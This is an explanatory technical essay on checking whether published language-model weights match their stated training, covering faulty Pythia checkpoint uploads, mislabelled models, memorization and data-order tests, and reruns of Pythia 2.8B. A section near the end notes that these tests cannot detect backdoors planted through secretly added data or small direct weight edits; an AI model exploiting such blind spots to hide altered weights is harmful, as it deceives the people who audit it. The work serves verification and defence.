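A rough match in the loss is weak evidence that the weights are right. *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) retrained the 160-million-weight Pythia with a different seed and measured its loss on text kept out of training. From step 2,000 onward, the retrained model's loss stayed within 0.056 of the published one's. At a gap of that size, one model gives the correct tokens roughly 6% less probability than the other. A checker who accepted differences of 0.06 would therefore accept a model from a different run. With the exact batch, the tolerance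 can be much tighter, because the same weights should give nearly the same loss each time. This check is harder for Pythia because its public loss records have gaps. Users asked EleutherAI for the loss curves, and one offered to add loss data to the project, but the offer was still open when Ecosyste.ms recorded it.

### Five generations of Pythia 2.8B

Retraining the deduplicated 2.8B model for the blog post required a sound step-0 checkpoint to start from. EleutherAI had published the 2.8B models in five sets of repositories, each with a standard and a deduplicated version, but three of the sets had faults.

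| Generation | Repositories | Standard model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pythia-2.7b`, `pythia-2.7b-deduped` | No fault noticed | No fault noticed |
| 2 | `pythia-2.8b-v0`, `pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0` | Identical to generation 1 | Identical to generation 1 |
| 3 | `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b`, `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-deduped` | Every checkpoint a copy of the final checkpoint of generations 1 and 2 | Same fault |
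| 4 | `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1`, `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-deduped-v1` | All checkpoints the same, and nearly equal to the deduplicated model's last step | No fault noticed |
| 5 | `pythia-2.8b`, `pythia-2.8b-deduped` | Single weight files as in generation 4; sharded files copied from the deduplicated model, step by step | No fault noticed |

The first two generations contain the original models, and the intact files in the last two come from a later retraining of the suite. The "neox-ckpt" repositories use the format of GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's training program. A "sharded" checkpoint is split across several files.

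Comparing two steps is enough to detect the problem with generation 3, because a model cannot have the same weights at steps 1,000 and 143,000. The same check detects the problem with the standard model in generation 4, but the cosine similarity shows where its weights came from. Their cosine with step 143,000 of the deduplicated model was above 0.99, whereas *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* gives about 0.45 for the original standard and deduplicated models (0.427 in its later table). The post does not explain the small difference between the generation 4 weights and the deduplicated model's.

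Someone who requests "pythia-2.8b" gets generation 5, and the error in its sharded files is the hardest to detect. The files come from the deduplicated model's training run. Because that run is real, the files differ from step to step, neighbouring checkpoints are plausible distances apart, and the loss falls as expected. Anyone using them to study how the standard model learned would have seen a normal learning curve for the wrong model. A checker could find the error by comparing the sharded files with the single file for the same step, or with the files in the deduplicated repository.

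Therefore, none of the three newest standard repositories held a reliable record of its own model. The deduplicated files for generations 4 and 5 were intact, although EleutherAI may have trained the deduplicated model on the wrong version of the Pile.

### About three years in public

EleutherAI announced the retrained suite on 3 April 2023, according to the copy of its project page in Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome*, an index of open-source software. It had created the model card in *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023) five days earlier. A December 2025 copy of the file list for the standard model, *pythia-2.8b*, shows that the main version had last changed more than two years before. The faulty files had therefore been public for about three years by the time of the blog post.

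*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* reports that EleutherAI was then fixing the files, but it is unclear whether the repair is complete. *pythia-2.8b*, an undated page by the software vendor DEV.co, gives the repository's last update as 9 June 2023, but the vendor may have collected that date before the repair. A repair also doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded. The documentation of Unity, a computing cluster at the University of Massachusetts, lists a copy of the 2.8B model downloaded on 2 April 2025, before the blog post reported the fault.

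These look like upload mistakes. A saboteur would have little reason to give every checkpoint the same weights, which anyone could notice by comparing two hashes. But for about three years nobody seems to have compared them, or at least nobody got them corrected. EleutherAI wrote on its project page that at least one other laboratory had verified all the results in the Pythia paper, but this kind of verification could miss the fault because repeating published results doesn't require opening every checkpoint. A hidden edit would probably change far less than an entire model, so it would be harder to find even for someone who looked.

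### Wrong labels and missing checkpoints

A checkpoint's name can give the wrong training step even if its weights are correct. EleutherAI trained the original, or "v0", models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion weights for 71,500 steps on batches of about 4.2 million tokens, and saved them every 500 steps. It then doubled the step numbers in the names to match the other models, whose batches were half as large. The v0 checkpoint named step 1,000 was therefore saved at step 500. The names work for comparing how much text the models had seen, because 500 steps on the larger batches and 1,000 on the smaller ones both cover about 2.1 billion tokens. A rerun needs the original step numbers and batch size, because the two schedules give different weights.

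EleutherAI disclosed the renumbering on its project page and used the smaller batch for every model in the 2023 retraining. According to EleutherAI's model card for *Pythia-14M*, the retraining also corrected the learning rate. In the original suite, the rate fell to zero for the two largest models but only to a tenth of its peak for the others.

According to Pythia Paths, the 6.9- and 12-billion-weight models in the retrained suite still have different random starting values from the smaller models because EleutherAI left a setting out of the two larger models' configurations. Comparing the spread of the weights at step 0 across model sizes can help find such differences without any training.

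EleutherAI has also changed the contents of some repositories. In January 2023, it found that a typo had made one model smaller than intended, and replaced it with a model of the right size. It made a more serious correction on 27 February 2026. Until then, the address of the standard 14-million-weight model had held one trained on the deduplicated Pile. Pythia Paths reports the same mix-up for the 31-million-weight model. EleutherAI had announced both models in November 2023 and said it planned to train deduplicated versions later, so it evidently believed it had published the standard ones.

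That mistake affected EleutherAI's PolyPythias study, which compares models trained from different seeds to see how much the seed matters. For the two smallest sizes, the model for seed 0 was trained on the deduplicated Pile and the models for seeds 1 to 9 on the standard one, so part of any difference between seed 0 and the rest may come from the data. Checking hashes and distances would not have caught the error, because the files were intact and only the label was wrong. EleutherAI still states on the model card for *Pythia-14M-deduped* that no standard variant exists.

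Checkpoints can also be missing. In the Hugging Face discussion *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, a user listed missing checkpoints for the 12-billion-weight model, including steps 49,000, 50,000 and 51,000. If the neighbouring files were there, a checker would have had to retrain from step 48,000 to step 52,000, which is 4,000 steps instead of the usual 1,000. The same user found no checkpoint labelled step 143,000 for nine other models. EleutherAI replied that it had uploaded the missing 12B files. Users also reported missing files in the GPT-NeoX repositories for the 6.9B and 12B models, and those reports stayed open for about a year or longer (EleutherAI, *neox-ckpt-pythia-6.9b-v1* and *neox-ckpt-pythia-12b-v1*).

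A release can also contain more than its documentation describes. On the Pythia project page, EleutherAI offers optimizer states for the final step and asks people to email for the others. Pythia Paths found many optimizer files for other steps in the GPT-NeoX repositories. The examples it sampled also contained the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random-number generator. Pythia is therefore better suited to reruns than its main model pages suggest, although the naming and coverage of these files are uneven.

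### Changes that developers disclosed

To repeat a training run, a checker has to know about any irregularities that arose during it. EleutherAI trained most Pythia models in fp16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. The 1-billion-weight model's loss jumped late in training, and EleutherAI could not fix the problem in fp16, so it trained that model in bf16, which covers a much wider range of values with fewer digits. A checker who used fp16 for this model would get different rounding and might see the same jump.

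The K2-V2 developers changed the learning rate schedule partway through pretraining. They had tested schedules on a small model and found that a cosine curve falling to zero worked well. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) reports that in the main run, the loss and the overall size of the weights stagnated once the rate fell below 1% of its peak. The developers then held the rate at 0.0000015 for the rest of pretraining.

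If the planned curve covered all 1.25 million steps, the learning rate would have reached that floor about 80,000 steps before the end. A checker who followed the original plan from there would keep lowering the rate and fail to reproduce the later checkpoints, even though nobody had tampered with them. Because the K2 Team reported the change and the value of the floor, a checker can use the right rate, and any mismatch in that stretch needs another explanation. Ai2's warning about its extra early OLMo 2 checkpoints is useful for the same reason.

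## Testing weights against the published data order

A checkpoint can be intact, carry the right step number and still come from the wrong training data, as Pythia's standard 14-million-weight model did until February 2026. The published data order can reveal this error, which comparing files would miss. A language model predicts text it has recently trained on slightly better than similar text it has never trained on, so anyone who knows which passages were used at which step can compute the model's loss on some of them and check for this difference. Computing the loss takes about a third of the computation of training on the same passage, and a small sample of passages is often enough.

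### Memorization between two checkpoints

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a test for an inspector who holds the data, code and intermediate checkpoints, much like the training transcript that Shavit had proposed. The loss on a passage is uninformative by itself, because some passages are easier than others and the model improves on nearly all text during training. They therefore compare each passage with a validation set, a collection of similar passages that the developer kept out of training. If $L(d,W)$ is the loss on passage $d$ of a model with weights $W$, and $D_v$ is the validation set, the memorization of $d$ is:

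$$\mathcal{M}(d,W)=\operatorname*{mean}_{d'\in D_v} L(d',W)\;-\;L(d,W)$$

Memorization is positive when the model predicts $d$ better than the average validation passage. It is also positive for an easy passage that the model never trained on, so the change over a segment is more useful. If $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the checkpoints at the start and end of segment $i$, the memorization delta is:

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d,i)=\mathcal{M}(d,W_i)-\mathcal{M}(d,W_{i-1})$$

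In an invented example, the average validation loss falls from 3.02 to 3.00 over a segment, and the loss on one of the segment's passages falls from 2.90 to 2.84. Memorization of that passage, measured as the average validation loss minus the passage's loss, rises from 0.12 to 0.16, a delta of 0.04. The passage's loss falls by 0.06, of which 0.02 is general improvement.

Memorization of a segment should be highest at the checkpoint immediately after it. At $W_{i-1}$ the model has not yet trained on the segment's passages. Each step in the segment then lowers the loss on one batch, and later steps on other passages undo part of that gain. If segments are 1,000 steps long, each batch is followed by 0 to 999 steps before the developer saves $W_i$, and by at least 1,000 before $W_{i+1}$.

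Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, studied the same effect in Pythia causally, by estimating how much better the model predicts a batch than it would have without training on it. Nobody can observe the same model without the batch, so they assumed that its performance on the batch would have changed in parallel with its performance on validation text. Their estimate for a segment at the next checkpoint then has the same form as the memorization delta, averaged over passages. If the assumption holds, the delta measures the effect of training on the segment, and the difficulty of the text cancels out.

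The assumption holds only if the validation text stayed out of training. EleutherAI never designated a validation set for Pythia, but the developers confirmed to Lesci and colleagues that they had not trained on the Pile's validation set.

### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 on web text for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. At each checkpoint, they measured the average memorization of passages from each 1,000-step segment of the training data. Memorization of a segment was highest at the checkpoint right after it. A comparison with a different random order confirmed that this pattern depended on the order of the data. The pattern also appeared in a run that went through the same data twice, reshuffled for the second pass.

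The Pythia tests used the deduplicated models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, with checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of each run. The pattern was clearer in larger models, where it was visible even in a sample of only 0.1% of each segment, or about 1,000 passages for Pythia.

The signal weakened as training went on, and the 70M model lost most of it. Over its last 18 checkpoints, the deltas of passages it had just trained on overlapped closely with those of validation passages. In the 1B run, the pattern was still clear at the end. Choi and colleagues connect the weakening with the learning rate, which shrinks towards the end of a run. Lesci and colleagues found that memorization of a passage right after the model trained on it also followed the learning-rate schedule across the Pythia sizes they studied. They suggest that a high rate moves the weights further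 towards what suits the current batch, which also overwrites more of what came before.

K2-V2 finished pretraining at under 1% of its peak learning rate, and the learning rate fell to zero at the end of each Olmicro stage. The memorization test would probably give a faint signal at those points, although it would be somewhat stronger in a larger model. This is inconvenient for a checker because the last segment of training produces the file that most people download.

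To test the pattern formally, Choi and colleagues take the median delta of passages drawn at random from the whole training run. If the passages listed for segment $i$ were no different from random ones, each would have an even chance of exceeding that median at $W_i$, and the number exceeding it would follow the same distribution as heads in fair coin tosses. If 65 of 100 listed passages exceed the median, the chance of getting at least that many by luck, called the p-value, is about 0.002. If 600 of 1,000 do, it is less than one in a billion. A small advantage can therefore be convincing with enough passages, and a checker can pool the counts from all the segments.

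Choi and colleagues also derived a limit on how much of a segment the developer could have skipped. Take the range that contains the lowest 10% of deltas among validation passages. Passages that the model trained on rarely fall in this range, but skipped passages would fall there as often as validation passages do. Let $F(\Pi_i)$ be the share of the segment's listed passages in the range, $F(D_v)$ the share of validation passages, and $\kappa$ the fraction of the segment that the developer skipped. Then:

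$$F(\Pi_i)\;\ge\;\kappa\,F(D_v)\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \kappa\;\le\;\frac{F(\Pi_i)}{F(D_v)}$$

If 1% of the listed passages fall in the range, the developer can have skipped at most 10% of them. This limit was tight for the published 410M and 1B Pythia models, but not for the 70M model. For the 1B model, it was still only about 5% when Choi and colleagues used every fifth checkpoint, 5,000 steps apart. This check therefore does not need checkpoints as close together as Pythia's.

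Choi and colleagues estimate that checking a 1% sample takes 1.3% of the computing power of the original run. The checker computes losses on the segment's passages at both checkpoints, on random training passages and on validation passages. That makes four sets of losses, each covering 1% of the data, and computing them takes a third of the computing power of training on the same amount of data.

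### Correlation with the order of the whole run

The memorization test needs the checkpoints on both sides of a segment. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that needs only one set of weights and the ordered list of training passages. The test was meant to let developers prove that somebody else's product runs on their model, but the same calculation shows whether a released model matches its own published data order.

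The idea is that passages from late in the run have had less time to fade, so a finished model should predict them slightly better than passages from early on. For a sample of $n$ passages, let $p(x_j)$ be the probability that the tested model gives to passage $x_j$, and let $t_j$ be the step at which the developer used it. The test divides $p(x_j)$ by $p_0(x_j)$, the probability from a reference model that did not train on this order, to allow for the passage's difficulty. The statistic is:

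$$\rho=\operatorname{corr}_{\text{rank}}\!\left(\log\frac{p(x_j)}{p_0(x_j)},\;t_j\right)$$

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings of the passages agree, on a scale from -1 to 1. The first ranks them by how well the model predicts them relative to the reference, and the second by training step.

The null hypothesis is that the tested model is independent of the training run. A developer who shuffles the data at random gives every passage the same chance of coming early or late, so a model with no connection to the run should not favour late passages. One could measure the effect of chance by reshuffling the step numbers many times and recomputing the correlation each time. For Spearman's correlation this is unnecessary, because statisticians already know how it varies by chance. With a large sample, the following quantity is close to a standard bell curve when the null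 hypothesis is true:

$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.01 from 10,000 passages gives $t=1$ and a p-value of about 0.16, which is little evidence. The same correlation from a million passages gives $t=10$ and a p-value of around $10^{-23}$. The number of passages matters because the correlations Kuditipudi and colleagues found were small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1.

The argument depends on the developer having shuffled the training data. If the easy text came last, even an unrelated model would predict late passages better than early ones. Comparing against a reference model would remove part of that effect but not necessarily all of it. Many developers train in stages on different data, as Ai2 did with OLMo 2, and Kuditipudi and colleagues recommend testing each stage separately, using the data order within that stage.

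The table gives p-values for some of the Pythia models, each tested against the order of the standard Pile and the order of the deduplicated Pile.

| Model, as labelled | Standard order | Deduplicated order |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | $9.6\times10^{-24}$ | 0.15 |
| 1.4B deduplicated | 0.96 | $5.4\times10^{-23}$ |
| 2.8B | $5.1\times10^{-62}$ | 0.35 |
| 2.8B deduplicated | $1.2\times10^{-60}$ | 0.91 |
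| 2.8B deduplicated, v0 | 0.73 | $3.3\times10^{-79}$ |
| 12B | $1.3\times10^{-184}$ | 0.95 |
| 12B deduplicated | 0.93 | $7.6\times10^{-158}$ |

The evidence gets stronger with size, as it did in the memorization test. Six models that had trained on neither order, among them Llama 3 8B and several versions of OLMo, gave p-values between 0.13 and 0.88. The smallest p-value for a base model tested against the wrong order was 0.016, for the v0 version of the standard 6.9B model. A value that low is unremarkable among dozens of comparisons, so a checker should require a much smaller one before accepting a match.

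Kuditipudi and colleagues describe the Pythia sample as 100,000 tokens in the main text but as 100,000 passages of 64 tokens in the appendix. Only the appendix figure fits the results. With 100,000 passages, a p-value of $10^{-60}$ corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05. With 100,000 tokens, or about 1,600 passages, the same p-value would require a correlation of about 0.4, far above the range they report. They computed a 6.9-billion-weight model's losses on a million such passages in roughly 75 minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor. At that speed, 100,000 passages take less than ten minutes, and a reference model of similar size doubles the time.

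The p-value depends heavily on the reference model. In one comparison on 20 million tokens, the deduplicated 6.9B Pythia model gave a p-value of 0.21 without a reference, 0.0079 with Llama 3 8B, and $8.0\times10^{-20}$ with the standard 6.9B Pythia. The best reference is a model of the same family and similar size that trained on nearly the same text in another order. All three p-values are much weaker than the $7.7\times10^{-135}$ that the same model gave in the main results from only 6.4 million tokens, so the two samples must have differed in some way other than size. The 64 tokens may have come from different parts of each training passage. In a separate experiment on OLMo 7B, the opening tokens gave the strongest signal.

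The OLMo results are weaker than Pythia's. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model gave a p-value of $5.4\times10^{-15}$ when tested against the data order of its own first stage, and 0.42 and 0.70 against the orders of two earlier OLMo generations. The first result is still decisive, but it took a million passages. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.008, a tenth of the value for Pythia's standard 6.9B model. OLMo 2's first stage was about 13 times as long as a Pythia run, and a second stage followed it. Either could have weakened the correlation.

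The data order was also harder to get for OLMo. Kuditipudi and colleagues thank two people, including an OLMo 2 developer, for helping to reconstruct the training data. The order of OLMo 1.7's second pass through the data was not available, so they used the first pass and a larger sample. With 256 million tokens, they could still detect the order of the first pass at a p-value below $10^{-4}$, even though the model had since trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens.

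It is less clear how long the trace lasts. Lesci and colleagues found that average memorization levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model trained on a passage, and that by the end of the first pass they could no longer detect it for many segments. If memorization stayed level after that point, the order of older passages would have little effect for a correlation to detect. But Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the deduplicated 6.9B model at step 140,000 on passages from the first 70,000 steps only, and got a p-value of about $2\times10^{-66}$. They used about six times as many passages per segment and a reference model that removes much of the noise, and a trace too faint to measure for any one segment can still be clear across thousands of passages.

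### The data behind pythia-2.8b-deduped

One model in the table fails the test on its stated data. EleutherAI documents pythia-2.8b-deduped as trained on the deduplicated Pile, but the p-value for that order is 0.91. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested the first and second passes through the data separately and got p-values of 0.91 and 0.81. For the order of the standard Pile, the p-value is $1.2\times10^{-60}$.

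Lesci and colleagues had come across the problem a year earlier. They analysed the deduplicated Pythia models but left out the 2.8B size. They noted briefly in an appendix that the checkpoints and the data order might not match, but did not look for the cause.

A p-value of 0.91 would not settle the matter by itself, because the test sometimes misses a real connection. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried it on a 1.4B Pythia model that an outside company had trained further on financial text, and got 0.64 on the order that the original model had certainly used. The 2.8B case is convincing because the model matched the other order. The older v0 version supports this conclusion, with $3.3\times10^{-79}$ on the deduplicated order and 0.73 on the standard one. The test therefore works at this size and on this dataset, and only the model from the 2023 retraining was trained on data that doesn't match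 its label. Later reruns of the training were consistent with this.

A test of whether the model had trained on particular texts could hardly have detected this. Nearly everything in the deduplicated Pile is also in the standard version, so the two runs differ mainly in the order of the passages.

*Lagged Coupling* (2026) confirmed by comparing hashes that the sharded files in the standard 2.8B repository are step-by-step copies of the deduplicated model's files. Since the deduplicated model actually trained on the standard Pile, the copies are standard-Pile weights, and the standard repository's label happens to be correct. The two repositories' p-values on the standard order, $5.1\times10^{-62}$ and $1.2\times10^{-60}$, are close because the test measured nearly the same weights twice. *Reader--Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) reports a separate fault in the standard repository,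 where steps 54,000 to 64,000 contain the final weights.

Researchers who compared the two 2.8B models to study the effects of deduplication would have been comparing near-copies of one model. Using one as the reference model for testing the other would have removed most of the signal, because the two assign almost the same probabilities. A checker who retrained the "deduplicated" model on its published data would have found a mismatch in every segment, even though nobody had tampered with the weights.

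An order test might also have caught the mix-up in the 14M model, but this is less certain. The trace was already weak in the model with 70 million weights, so a model a fifth of that size might need a very large sample.

### What a pass leaves open

A very small p-value is strong evidence that the weights come from a run on the stated data in roughly the stated order. A developer who had trained on a different dataset, or on the same one in another order, would do no better than chance. With the memorization test, a checker can establish this for each segment separately, and can also conclude from the limit on skipped data that the model trained on most of the listed data.

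Both tests are coarse, so they can confirm the data order only roughly. Choi and colleagues point out that their test can only establish whether a passage belongs to its assigned segment, so a developer who rearranged the batches within a segment would still pass. The order test is hardly more sensitive to such rearrangement, because moving passages around within a span of 1,000 steps in a Pythia run changes their positions by at most 0.7% of the run's length.

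Neither test can rule out that a model was trained further on other text. Kuditipudi and colleagues designed theirs to work despite such training, because they wanted to recognise a model after somebody else had trained it further. Their test gave almost the same result for OLMo 2 7B before and after Ai2 trained it into an assistant. The p-value was $5.4\times10^{-15}$ before this training, $1.9\times10^{-15}$ after Ai2 trained the model to follow instructions, and $3.1\times10^{-14}$ after the remaining stages.

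EleutherAI published an "intervention" version of the deduplicated 6.9B Pythia model, which is a closer parallel to a hidden edit. Its name links it to Biderman and colleagues' experiment on pronouns and gender bias. On the original order, the test gave $5.1\times10^{-137}$ for this version and $7.7\times10^{-135}$ for the unaltered model. Someone with only the altered weights and the original data would have had no reason to doubt the weights.

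The memorization test has the same weakness because a checker can compute losses only on passages in the published list, which omits any text a developer secretly added. Choi and colleagues state that their methods do not address small additions of data and therefore cannot yet find a backdoor planted that way. The methods also cannot detect small direct changes to the weights, because both tests rely entirely on losses on ordinary passages, which such a change could leave almost the same.

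Choi and colleagues therefore use the loss tests mainly to choose which training segments to retrain. They retrain the segments with suspicious results and also some chosen at random, because if a developer added data to every segment, none would stand out from the rest.

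## Retraining from published checkpoints: what independent attempts found

Retraining a segment is a stricter check than the loss tests because it compares every weight with its published value. It is one kind of reproduction, but people also use that word for work that cannot test published weights.

### Reruns, repeats and lookalikes

Someone who reruns a published segment of training knows in advance what the result should be, apart from rounding, so a mismatch is evidence about those particular weights.

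When researchers repeat a developer's recipe with a new seed, the new model starts from different random weights and usually sees different batches, so its weights should not match the original's. Dahiya and Blondin repeated the first 10,000 steps of the 160-million-weight Pythia recipe with a new seed because Pythia's checkpoints were too far apart for their study. They were studying a period early in training when the model does worse than chance on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They saved 104 checkpoints, against Pythia's 21 over the same stretch, and found that performance was lowest at step 2,850, between two of Pythia's checkpoints. At step 1,000, their model's loss still differed from the published model's by 0.287, but this difference is not evidence either way about whether anyone altered the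 published weights.

Someone can also build a comparable model from a description of the method. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine* (2026), a blogger who had trained models in the style of GPT-2 reported that OpenAI's weights did better on a test of instruction following. The blogger suspected that OpenAI had used much more training data than theory recommends, but overtraining new models closed little, if any, of the gap. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights without the training text, so outsiders cannot retrace the run to find out whether the difference comes from the data, the settings or something else.

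Some retraining experiments fall between these types. Biderman and colleagues retrained the end of Pythia runs on text with altered pronouns. They started from stored checkpoints, as in a rerun, but changed the data on purpose and compared the models' behaviour.

### Fifty runs of the Pythia recipe

Retraining with new seeds cannot verify a published checkpoint, but it shows how much runs that faithfully follow the same recipe differ. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new models on the standard Pile, nine at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. With the original Pythia runs, this gives ten seeds per size. Each new run has checkpoints at the same 154 points in training as the originals, which makes about 7,000 new checkpoints in total.

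A new seed changed both the starting weights and the text that the model saw at each step. Pythia's training program shuffles whole documents before joining them and cutting the result into passages, so a new seed produces different passages as well as a different order. To separate the two effects, EleutherAI trained six more models with 160 million weights each. According to EleutherAI's *PolyPythias*, the collection page for the suite, three differ from the original only in the data order and three only in the starting weights.

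The average results were stable. For each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, and the models improved at about the same steps. Most of the improvement came after step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal states. The classifiers' results followed similar paths across seeds and sizes.

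Individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of each model with those of the seed-0 model of the same size, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled near 0.5 from about step 10,000. If two models would agree on a quarter of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of them. Two honest runs can therefore score about the same and still give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

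The mix-up over the seed-0 models' training data affects all of these agreement figures for the two smallest sizes, because each comparison includes the seed-0 model.

Two runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model, had sudden jumps in the loss and ended with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. To trace the problem, Van der Wal and colleagues sorted each run's checkpoints into five states, based on statistics of the weights such as their overall size. The other runs passed through the states in order, but these two missed a transition and later went back to an earlier state. They began to diverge from the others long before their test scores fell.

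An unusual path through training is weak evidence of tampering, because two of the ten runs at this size followed one without any interference. The method also required nine sibling runs for comparison, and developers rarely train a large model ten times. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a suite of ten 7-billion-weight models trained from different seeds, but its checkpoints are not public.

A change of seed near the end of training can also leave a measurable difference. Kuditipudi and colleagues designed a test to tell whether a text came from a particular model. They started from an intermediate checkpoint, retrained several copies on the remaining data in other orders, and compared the probability that each model gave to the text. If $\ell_0$ is the log-probability from the original model, and $\bar{\ell}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation across the copies, the score is:

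$$z=\frac{\ell_0-\bar{\ell}}{s}$$

A high score means that the original model assigns the text a much higher probability than the copies do. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on 3-million-weight models they trained on children's stories. When the copies repeated only the last 2% of training, 320 tokens of text were enough for a p-value below 0.001.

A larger test used the three runs Ai2 had made on the same 50 billion tokens at the end of OLMo 2's pretraining, with text generated from one run and the other two serving as the copies. With 640 tokens, about a page, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1-billion-weight model and 0.001 for the 7-billion-weight model. The p-values varied a lot because two copies give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. For the larger model, the middle half ran from about 0.000001 to 0.06. Even so, a page of text was often enough to separate models that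 shared about 99% of their pretraining, so training on the right data in the wrong order is unlikely to reproduce the published model.

EleutherAI has published the data order for each PolyPythias seed. The model card for *pythia-160m-seed1* has instructions for tokenizing the Pile, downloading the index files for the chosen seed and reading the text with GPT-NeoX. Anyone checking these models can therefore rerun their training too, and the smallest have only 14 million weights.

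### The rerun of Pythia 2.8B

Kuditipudi and colleagues had found that pythia-2.8b-deduped matched the data order of the standard Pile. To follow up on this, the blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* reports retraining the model from its published starting weights on both the standard and the deduplicated Pile, to see which result came closer to the published checkpoint. Starting from the published weights at step 0 avoided random differences in initialization and the need for a stored optimizer state.

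The author also tried to restore the original software. The GPT-NeoX code for Pythia came with two recipes for building the environment. One used PyTorch 1.10 (a machine-learning library) with CUDA 11.1 (Nvidia's software for its processors), and the other used PyTorch 1.13 with CUDA 11.7. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman confirmed that the older versions were the right ones.

EleutherAI had trained the model on 64 Nvidia A100 GPUs, but the author had only 8 or 16 A40s and, for a limited time, 8 A100s with more memory than the originals. Each training step used a batch of 1,024 passages. With 64 GPUs, each GPU could process its 16 passages together, but with 8 GPUs, each had 128, too many to hold in memory at once. The program therefore processed a few passages at a time and added up the gradients before changing the weights, a method called gradient accumulation. With 8 passages at a time on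 each of 8 GPUs, each batch took 16 accumulation steps.

No rerun matched the published weights bit for bit. The table gives the L2 distance between each rerun and the published checkpoint.

| GPUs | Passages per GPU at once | Accumulation steps | Distance, standard Pile | Distance, deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 A40 | 4 | 32 | 3.75 | 3.93 |
| 8 A40 | 8 | 16 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 16 A40 | 8 | 8 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
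| 8 A100 | 16 | 8 | 2.69 | 3.01 |

The standard Pile gave the closer result in every row, and again with the newer software, where its distance was 2.73 and the deduplicated Pile's was 2.98. The author ran the same experiment on a control, the deduplicated 70-million-weight model, whose data nobody had questioned. For that model, the deduplicated Pile gave the closer result.

All these differences are small. The cosine similarity to the published 2.8B weights was at least 0.99998 in every run, for both versions of the Pile. This is partly because the runs were short. The post does not give the number of steps behind the 2.8B results, but its other figures set a rough limit. For two sets of weights of similar size pointing in nearly the same direction:

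$$L_2\approx \lVert w\rVert\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$$

Here $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector, which the distances and cosine similarities in the post imply is about 670. The original standard and deduplicated 2.8B runs had a cosine similarity of 0.993 at step 1,000, which would put them about 80 apart. The reruns on the two datasets were 2 to 4 away from the published weights, so the author almost certainly stopped well before step 1,000, leaving more than 99% of the original training untested.

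### Why the reruns missed

The author concluded that the number of accumulation steps affected the match more than any other setting. To explain this, the author quoted Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which said that adding gradients in different groups changes the rounding. The explanation is plausible, but the post's results do not fit it well.

Changing the GPU type, the attention code or the software versions also changes rounding, but none of these changes moved the distance by more than 0.03. The last row of the table tests accumulation directly, because it has half as many accumulation steps as the second row on the same number of GPUs. The distance on the standard Pile hardly changed, from 2.72 to 2.69. It fell to 2.36 only with 16 GPUs. The number of GPUs may therefore matter as much as the number of accumulation steps, although it cannot explain why the first row is so much worse than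 the second.

A known bug in gradient accumulation does not explain the results either. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) describes the bug, which made many training programs mishandle batches of uneven length. If one group has 10 tokens with an average loss of 4 and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 2, the average over all tokens is 2.2, but a program that averages the two group averages gets 3. Pythia's passages all have the same length, so both methods give the same result.

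If a rerun on the right data misses by $a$, and switching to the wrong data adds a difference $d$ in an unrelated direction, the rerun on the wrong data misses by $\sqrt{a^2+d^2}$. Solving for $d$ gives 1.18, 1.27, 1.16 and 1.35 for the four rows of the table. Replacing the text of every batch therefore added a difference of about 1.2 or 1.3, while the reruns on the apparently correct text still missed by 2.36 or more.

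It would be surprising if rounding did more than a complete change of text. It is possible, though, because in the first few steps Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate however small its gradient is, so a rounding error that flips the sign of a tiny gradient can move the weight in the wrong direction. The reruns may instead have differed from the original in some way that the author had not found, such as the batches.

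An experiment on the 70-million-weight model supports the second explanation. The author trained it for 128 steps on the preshuffled deduplicated Pile, once with the program's own shuffling on and once with it off. The two runs ended at distances of 3.89 and 3.93 from the published checkpoint, even though the author had confirmed that they saw different text. If either run had used the original order, it should have come much closer than the other. A run on the deduplicated Pile without preshuffling ended at a distance of 5.14, about as far away as a run on the standard Pile (5.06).

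Two further tests could settle the question, but the post reports neither. One is to print the rerun's batches and compare them with those from EleutherAI's script. The other is to run the same configuration twice on the same machines, which would show how much of the error is random. Until someone runs these tests, the post's distances are better read as what one careful person achieved with limited hardware than as the smallest error a faithful rerun can have.

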